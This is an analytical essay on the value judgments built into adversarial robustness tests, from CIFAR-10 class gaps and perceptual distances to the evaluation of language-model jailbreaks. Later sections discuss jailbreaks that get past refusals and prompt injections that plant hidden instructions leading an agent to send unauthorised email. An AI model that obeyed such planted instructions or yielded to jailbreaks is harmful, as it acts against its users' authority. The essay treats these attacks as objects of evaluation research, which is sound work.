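| Class | Unaltered, ordinary training | Unaltered, adversarial training | Attacked at 8/255, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
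| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the undefended network misread every picture in every class. Adversarial training therefore saved 66 of every 100 attacked cars but only 17 of every 100 attacked cats. Cats also paid the most for it, with 23.5 more errors per 100 unaltered pictures, against 4.3 for cars. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so a shortage of cats can't be the reason. (The paper's figure for the cat's error on unaltered pictures varies between 32.8% and 34.8% from one place to another, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

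Xu and colleagues explain the gap using two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose each input is a single number. The compact class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the spread-out class centres on +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the classifier picks one cut-off between them. An attacker with radius ε can push every input ε towards the cut-off. The best robust cut-off is therefore the best ordinary cut-off after each class's centre is moved ε towards the other. The errors below are for unaltered inputs.

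| Radius | Best cut-off | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% |

As the radius grows, the cut-off moves into the spread-out class, which is the harder one. Error rises on that class and falls on the easier one, although the average error hardly changes at first. Xu and colleagues prove this for a more general version of the task. The theory explains the direction of the gap on CIFAR-10, but not why even cars, an easy class, became harder to recognise after adversarial training.

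They then tried two remedies. One gives more weight in training to errors in classes that lag behind. The other trains those classes at a larger radius, up to 16/255.

| Training | Average error, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average error, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| More weight for lagging classes | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
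| Larger radius for lagging classes | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The data account for some of the gap between classes. The undefended network misread cats 9.5 points more often than cars, and after adversarial training the difference was 28.7 points, so on a crude reading the data explain about a third. The training objective explains a good part of the rest, since changing only the weights cut the worst class's error on unaltered pictures by 11 points while raising the average error by half a point. The second remedy suggests that using a single radius for all classes also contributes. The choice of L-infinity seems to matter less, because Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with L2 training and with randomized smoothing. They also saw similar gaps on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

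A drawback of the larger radius is that people may see a different animal in some cat pictures altered by 16/255. Tests at 8/255 with the original labels can't show this.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) addresses these gaps by training against the mixture of classes that is worst for the network, but leaves open why the classes' robust accuracies tend to fall into two clusters. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) tabulates which wrong labels each class receives under attack and penalises a measure of the table's size. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the gaps in a finished model without attacking or retraining it, so a buyer could check a model whose developer reported only average robustness.

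### When the groups are people

Differences in robustness between classes such as cat and dog matter mainly as a warning that similar differences could arise between groups of people. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as having robustness bias if one group's pictures lie much closer than other pictures to a point where the model changes its answer. For each group, the paper plots a robustness curve, which shows the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than a given distance from such a point.

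Computing the exact distance is too hard for deep networks, so Nanda and colleagues bound it from both sides. A successful attack shows that the distance is no larger than the change it made, and randomized smoothing gives a distance within which the answer can't change. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, they found less robust subgroups in almost every case, and some of those groups differed by race or gender. In one example, an L2 change of 0.5 altered a model's guess at the age of a Black woman, while a change of the same size didn't alter its guess for a white man. The two photographs illustrate the harm but don't measure it. Nanda and colleagues call guessing age from a face a flawed task and use it only to make the point.

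They attribute the bias both to the data and to the complicated boundaries that deep networks learn. In a constructed example, two classifiers label every unaltered point correctly. Within the same distance, an attacker can fool the first on 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other, and the second on 30% of each. The second classifier is equally robust for both subgroups without losing ordinary accuracy, so the data did not make the inequality unavoidable in that case.

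Testing only at a large radius can hide such a bias. The undefended network that Xu and colleagues tested failed on every class at 8/255, so it looked equally weak on all of them. At 1/255 some classes might have held up much better than others, and a separate curve for each group would show any such difference.

### Equal averages, unequal harm

Suppose two models read four kinds of road sign, and a tester attacks 100 pictures of each kind. The table shows how many pictures each model still reads correctly.

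| Sign | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30 | 90 |
| Give way | 50 | 70 |
| Speed limit | 70 | 50 |
| Parking | 90 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

Both models have a robust accuracy of 60% and get 30% on their worst class, so a leaderboard that reported both numbers would still rank them equal. If misreading a stop sign does ten times as much harm as any other error, model A's total harm is 790 (70 × 10 + 50 + 30 + 10) and model B's is 250. Equalising the classes, as Xu and colleagues aim to do, would give a model that reads 60 of every 100 signs in each class, for a total of 520. That is better than A but worse than B, so equal accuracy across signs is not the safest choice.

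The harm also depends on which wrong label the model gives. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Zhang and Evans, applies to attacked inputs an approach that researchers had used for ordinary neural network errors since at least 1998. Someone sets a cost for each wrong answer for each true label. For example, reading a stop sign as a speed limit might cost 10 and reading it as a give-way sign might cost 2. If an attacker can make model A read 30 of 100 stop signs as speed limits and another 40 only as give-way signs, the total cost is 380. If the attacker could make it read all 70 only as give-way signs, the total would be 140, with the same 30% robust accuracy on stop signs.

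A cost table keeps the norm and radius the same and changes only how much each failure inside the ball counts. Filling it in requires the same judgment about harm that Rudner and Douglas describe, and a car maker and a map publisher would fill it in differently. A tester could serve both by publishing, for each true label, how often an attacker can force each wrong one. This takes more work than the usual test, which stops at the first wrong answer. With ten classes, the tester has to attack every picture nine times, once for each wrong label.

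## Whether other definitions of an allowed change avoid the choice

A cost table does not change the norm ball. Other researchers have tried to define allowed changes with a better distance, or without a distance. If one of these definitions worked without anyone deciding which changes matter, the value judgment in the usual test would be a defect that better mathematics could remove.

### What a perfect distance would have to know

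The earlier result that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier has a short proof. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labels if, for every picture, all pictures with the same label are closer to it than any picture with a different label. With such a distance for handwritten digits, somebody could take one example of each digit from 0 to 9 and measure how far a new digit is from each of the ten. If the new digit is a 4, the definition guarantees that the example of a 4 is the nearest, because it is the only one with the same label. Copying the label of the nearest example would therefore classify any handwritten digit correctly.

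The proof also works in reverse. Someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned, but it contains no information beyond the labels.

An aligned distance therefore can't serve as independent evidence about which changes preserve a label, because whoever built it must already have decided that for every possible picture. Tramèr and colleagues assume a "labelling oracle" that knows the correct answers, and in their experiments a group of people acts as the oracle. If two groups disagree about a label, each has its own aligned distance, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

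The proof applies only to distances that are right everywhere. A distance could still be useful if it were right most of the time, or only for pictures close to real photographs. L-infinity is already good enough at 1/255, where nobody doubts the label. The practical question is how much larger a change a better distance can allow without putting the label in doubt, and what its designers have to decide to build it.

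### Distances computed by a neural network

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measure changes with LPIPS, a distance that uses a neural network. To compare two pictures, they pass each one through an image classifier and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. After rescaling these so that large layers don't dominate, they take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. Two pictures are close if the network processes them in nearly the same way. Training then follows Mądry's formula, except that it allows every change whose LPIPS distance is below a limit.

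The LPIPS paper fits weights for the activations to human similarity judgments. It also reports that the distance works well without those weights, and Laidlaw and colleagues use the unweighted version. Human judgment enters their method when they choose which network computes the distance and how large a distance to allow.

Laidlaw and colleagues based both decisions on judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second picture, and said whether the two were the same. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths. When the two pictures were identical, workers still called them different 4.1% of the time. Of the networks compared, AlexNet gave the distances that correlated best with the share of workers who noticed a change, at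 0.94. Even distances from an untrained network matched the workers' answers better than L2 distance did.

That correlation compares averages for whole groups of pictures, so the distance could still be inaccurate for a particular picture. The workers also had less chance to spot differences than the participants in the study by Sen and colleagues, who could flip back to the original whenever they liked. A threshold based on one-second views would therefore suit casual viewing better than careful inspection.

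The study also helps with tests that combine several norms. Laidlaw and colleagues set each radius so that workers noticed each kind of change about equally often. The table shows the results on 100 ImageNet classes at the middle strength for five attacks: L-infinity, L2, altered JPEG compression, spatial warping and recolouring. A picture counts in the last column only if the network withstood all five.

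| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% |

The LPIPS network was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it withstood all of them on 32.5% of the pictures, more than twice the share for the next best network. This is good evidence that LPIPS groups together changes that people find similar but pixel norms put far apart. The LPIPS network was about nine points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the network trained against L-infinity attacks, and it was also weaker against those attacks.

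When Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the worst change within the LPIPS limit, the network's own standard, its accuracy fell to 2.4%, and no other network they tested did better. A tester who adopted this limit would find that nearly every model fails on nearly every picture, and would have to lower the limit to tell the models apart. How far to lower it is the same kind of decision as choosing between 4/255 and 8/255, though a buyer can interpret "12% of viewers noticed" more easily than either fraction.

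The distance can also be wrong in ways that a pixel norm can't. According to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), every distance that relies on a neural network can itself be attacked adversarially. An attacker might find a picture that LPIPS rates as close to the original even though people see something else in it. A tester would then count the model's new answer as an error when it was correct. Laidlaw and colleagues had workers judge pictures from their own LPIPS attacks, which reduces this worry for those attacks, but other attacks might still find such pictures.

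One version of their training makes the rule even harder to determine, because the network being trained also computes the distance. The set of changes it must resist therefore shifts as it learns. For evaluation, they measure distance with a fixed AlexNet. To find out what an LPIPS limit permits, a critic has to run the particular network that computes the distance, whereas anyone can work out what 8/255 permits without running a network.

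### Directions taken from the training labels

Muthukumar and colleagues use a dataset's existing labels instead of human similarity ratings. Their method, projected displacement, accounts for the direction of a change as well as its size. It treats the directions from each picture toward pictures of other classes as unsafe, and a change counts as more threatening the further it moves the picture in one of those directions.

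Suppose a picture has two pixels, both at 0.4, and the only picture from another class has pixels at 1.0 and 0.4. The distance between them is 0.6, and the method assigns a threat of 1 to moving halfway to the other picture. Raising the first pixel by 0.3 does this, so it has a threat of 1. Lowering the first pixel by 0.3, or raising the second by 0.3, has a threat of 0. All three changes have the same size under every Lp norm.

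For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues pick 50 representative training pictures from each class, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions for every picture. The threat of a change is its largest value along any of these directions. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip each have an L-infinity size of 240/255, close to the maximum. Their threats are 0.38 for stronger colours, 0.82 for random noise, 1.30 for motion blur, and 3.16 for a change that produces an object of a different class.

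They then measured 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. No L-infinity limit could admit most of these corruptions and still exclude changes to another class. A limit on projected displacement could, and so could one on DreamSim, a network-based distance that its designers tuned to human similarity judgments. The result for projected displacement is useful for tasks such as reading scans, where even experts may find it hard to rate how similar two pictures are.

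However, the class changes in this test were easy to detect, because each one replaced a whole picture with another from the validation set. A small edit that turns a 3 into a 5, or a tumour that fades into the tissue around it, would be a harder test. The usual threshold of 1 also excludes the motion blur in the rose hip example, although Muthukumar and colleagues say the blurred picture keeps its label.

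They set the threshold at roughly half the average threat of the class-changing replacements, and call this coarse. They also chose to put the danger point halfway along each line. If they had put it a quarter of the way along, every threat would double, and a threshold of 1 would admit only what a threshold of 0.5 admits now. The fraction and the threshold together therefore act as a radius.

Muthukumar and colleagues also prove that an exact version of the method would never conflict with correct classification, since a perfect labeller would pass the test at a threshold of 1. But the exact version requires the distance to the true class boundary in every direction, which only a perfect labeller could supply, so their proof has the same circularity as the one by Tramèr and colleagues.

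In practice, the training set replaces the perfect labeller. If a hospital's training scans contain no example of a rare tumour, the method has no direction that leads towards one, so it may count a change that adds or removes such a tumour as harmless. This puts patients whom the dataset represents badly at risk, as does averaging robust accuracy over random test pictures.

Two variants let the tester add further judgments. One uses an outline of the main object and ignores everything outside it, so a change to the background alone has a threat of zero. A tester who used it would require models to withstand any change to the background, as the realistic attack on handwritten digits did. The other uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to treat confusing a foxhound with a fire truck as worse than confusing it with a wolfhound. A car maker would want a different ordering,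 because mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is dangerous even though the two are close in meaning.

Scores also depend on the attack. When Muthukumar and colleagues limited the attacker to changes that were small under both L-infinity (at 16/255) and projected displacement, the robust accuracy of all six ImageNet models rose. One model went from 4% to 17% and overtook another that went from 5% to 13%. Some of the increase may come from a weaker search, since they ran the standard attack and then pulled its results back inside the new limit. They note that attacks adapted to the new limit often give lower scores.

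### Leaving the verdict to people

A tester can also drop the distance limit and count any picture as a valid attack if the model labels it differently than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the unrestricted threat model. It allows a visible sticker on a road sign, which a rule based on what people notice would exclude.

Without a distance limit, a worst-case score does not separate good models from bad ones. If the attacker may submit any picture of a cat, a model that misreads one cat in a thousand fails on cats, and so does a model that misreads half of them. Tramèr and colleagues kept a limit in their definition partly because an ordinary digit that the model happens to misread would otherwise count as an attack. An unrestricted test needs another measure, such as how many tries an attacker needs or how often a fixed set of attackers succeeds.

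Defining an allowed change by human judgment also takes people's time, which is expensive. Tramèr and colleagues therefore made one set of altered digits, had people label it once, and tested every model on it. Attacks designed for each model would have been stronger, but each would have needed new labels. With a limited budget, the tester has to choose between searching thoroughly for errors and checking the labels thoroughly. As in the studies of norm balls, the tester also has to choose the judges and how many of them must agree. But here people judge the pictures that decide the score, whereas a norm ball extends one old label to pictures that nobody has seen.

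### Refusing harmful requests

Language model developers face a related problem. They train their models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. Whether a model produced something it should have withheld depends on the developer's harm policy, a written account of which outputs the model must refuse to produce.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this test has no norm ball. Whether an image classifier is wrong depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer, so researchers needed a limit that kept the input's meaning fixed. A forbidden output is forbidden whatever the prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original prompt.

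A judgment about which outputs are too harmful to allow therefore replaces the judgment about which changes are too small to matter. The new judgment can be written in ordinary language, so people who know nothing about norms can read it and object. Rudner would probably count that as an improvement, since he worried about scientists who make value judgments without noticing.

Rando and colleagues nonetheless think the change has made research harder, because problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old image problems. They argue that ten more years of work might bring little real progress. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and using another language model as the judge doesn't provide one. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. A defence that filters replies with something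 similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Human judges without expertise often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Some researchers reply that refusal is the easier problem, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs and never has to get a label right. Rando and colleagues answer that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, so it is hard to establish that a model will never produce it. They also discuss the view that the field is now working on real security rather than a toy problem, and accept that showing a real danger can be valuable even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems, with norm-bounded changes as the example to follow. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier helped to show that norm balls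 around handwritten digits contain images whose correct label differs from the original digit's. Their recommendation doesn't require the norm to be right, because it is based on everyone being able to measure the problem in the same way.

Prompt injections, which plant hidden instructions for an AI agent, have a clearer test. The attacker often wants the agent to take a specific action, such as sending an email the user didn't ask for, and a tester can check whether the agent sent it. Someone still has to decide what the user authorised, but that is usually less controversial than deciding what counts as harmful.

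### How often graders agree

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade the same replies. About 300 of the requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The table gives the results in English, as raw agreement and as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

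| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | 74% (alpha −0.04) | 92% (alpha 0.60) |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (alpha 0.40) | 95% (alpha 0.90) |
| Did it give warnings? | 82% (alpha 0.13) | 81% (alpha 0.52) |

Agreement of 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because graders can often agree even when their verdicts don't depend on the replies. If five graders called every reply safe and the sixth called every reply unsafe, two thirds of the pairs of verdicts would still agree. Something close to this happened, because the graders applied different policies to the same text. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the others called most of it safe.

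The graders did much better on violence and crime, partly because the cases were easy. The model that wrote the replies mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers. All six graders were small or ageing models by late 2026, and stronger ones might apply a rule more consistently. But stronger graders wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should estimate someone's credit score, which is a question about the rule itself.

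A detailed written policy helps only partly. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) asked three leading models of the time whether replies complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was moderate at 0.42. They disagreed, for example, about a home-school curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found no scientific falsehood in it, but a curriculum can mislead by omission, and the specification did not settle whether that counts.

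The choice of grader may affect scores more than the choice of policy. In *SpecEval* (2025), two graders' scores for the same model under the same policy could differ by more than 0.09. Switching between the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic left nearly every grader within 0.05 of the average grader. These figures show which graders are strict or lenient, but they don't establish that the three policies require the same behaviour. The policies differ in places, such as on copying copyrighted text.

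Comparisons of automated graders with people give mixed results. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human graders called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The totals are close, but the two could have disagreed on anywhere from 14 to 286 replies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared verdicts reply by reply. A person who hadn't seen the automated grader's verdicts labelled 618 replies, most of them chosen because they were hard for the grader. The person agreed with the grader on 79% of the 80 replies where its five judgments were unanimous, but on only 56% of the 341 where they were split, which is no better than chance. The person also found more breaches, 494 against the grader's 402. With only one annotator, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the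 grader's errors and how much from that person's strictness.

Image labels are far more stable. Almost everyone agrees about what an ordinary 7 looks like, so a tester can rely on that agreement without mentioning it, at least while the changes stay small. People agree much less about financial advice.

### Prompt length and number of tries

Because jailbreaks have no natural limit, Rando and colleagues mention that researchers could study toy versions that allow, for example, only additions of a fixed length or limited edits to a sentence. They say researchers have largely avoided such limits so they can study unbounded attackers.

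A limit on length would look like a radius, but it would measure how much freedom the attacker has. A radius of 8/255 is supposed to keep a picture's meaning the same, while a limit of 20 words preserves nothing in particular and doesn't need to. A length limit is therefore easier to justify when a real system imposes it. If a customer-service form accepts 500 characters, a tester can use 500 characters, and anyone can check the form. If a benchmark allows 20 words to keep the computation manageable, the number is as conventional as 8/255.

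Testers must also choose how many tries to allow an attacker. Suppose one model always complies with a certain 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, however often the attacker asks. A second model has a 1% chance of complying on each try, whatever the request. After one try per request, the attacker has succeeded on 10% of requests with the first model and 1% with the second. After 10 tries the success rates are almost equal, and after 100 they are 10% and 63%. A tester who allows one try would therefore recommend the second model, while a tester who allows 100 would recommend the first.

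A service that closes an account after five refused requests limits the number of tries, at least for users who can't easily open another account. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't limit tries, because anyone can run the model privately as often as they like, so a score at 100 tries is little evidence of safety for that developer. A tester could publish the success rate at every number of tries, just as they could publish accuracy at every radius, so readers can find the one that matches their own system.

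### Who can dispute the judgment

In a norm-bounded test, somebody judges how large a change to allow before the test begins, often years before, in a paper about something else. The radius is public, but a patient cannot tell from "8/255" that an allowed change could erase their faint tumour. Disputing the radius takes an experiment with human judges, like the ones on handwritten digits. Once people accept it, there is little left to argue about, because every tester will agree on whether a picture is misclassified.

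A refusal test involves value judgments throughout its scoring. A nurse or a bank customer can read the harm policy and say that it forbids too much or too little. But the score depends on thousands of verdicts, usually from a language model, and outsiders see only the average. When two laboratories report different refusal rates, readers can't tell whether the models differ or only the graders. Perceptual distances have part of the same problem, because their judgments are encoded in a network's weights, where they are hard to inspect.

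Publishing the individual verdicts would let outsiders check them. Tramèr and colleagues released their altered digits with the labels people gave them, and Laidlaw and colleagues released their picture pairs with the workers' answers, so critics can dispute individual cases. Refusal benchmarks could do the same for most replies, but they can't safely publish replies that contain working instructions for serious harm. Outsiders can dispute the policy on those replies but can't check the score.
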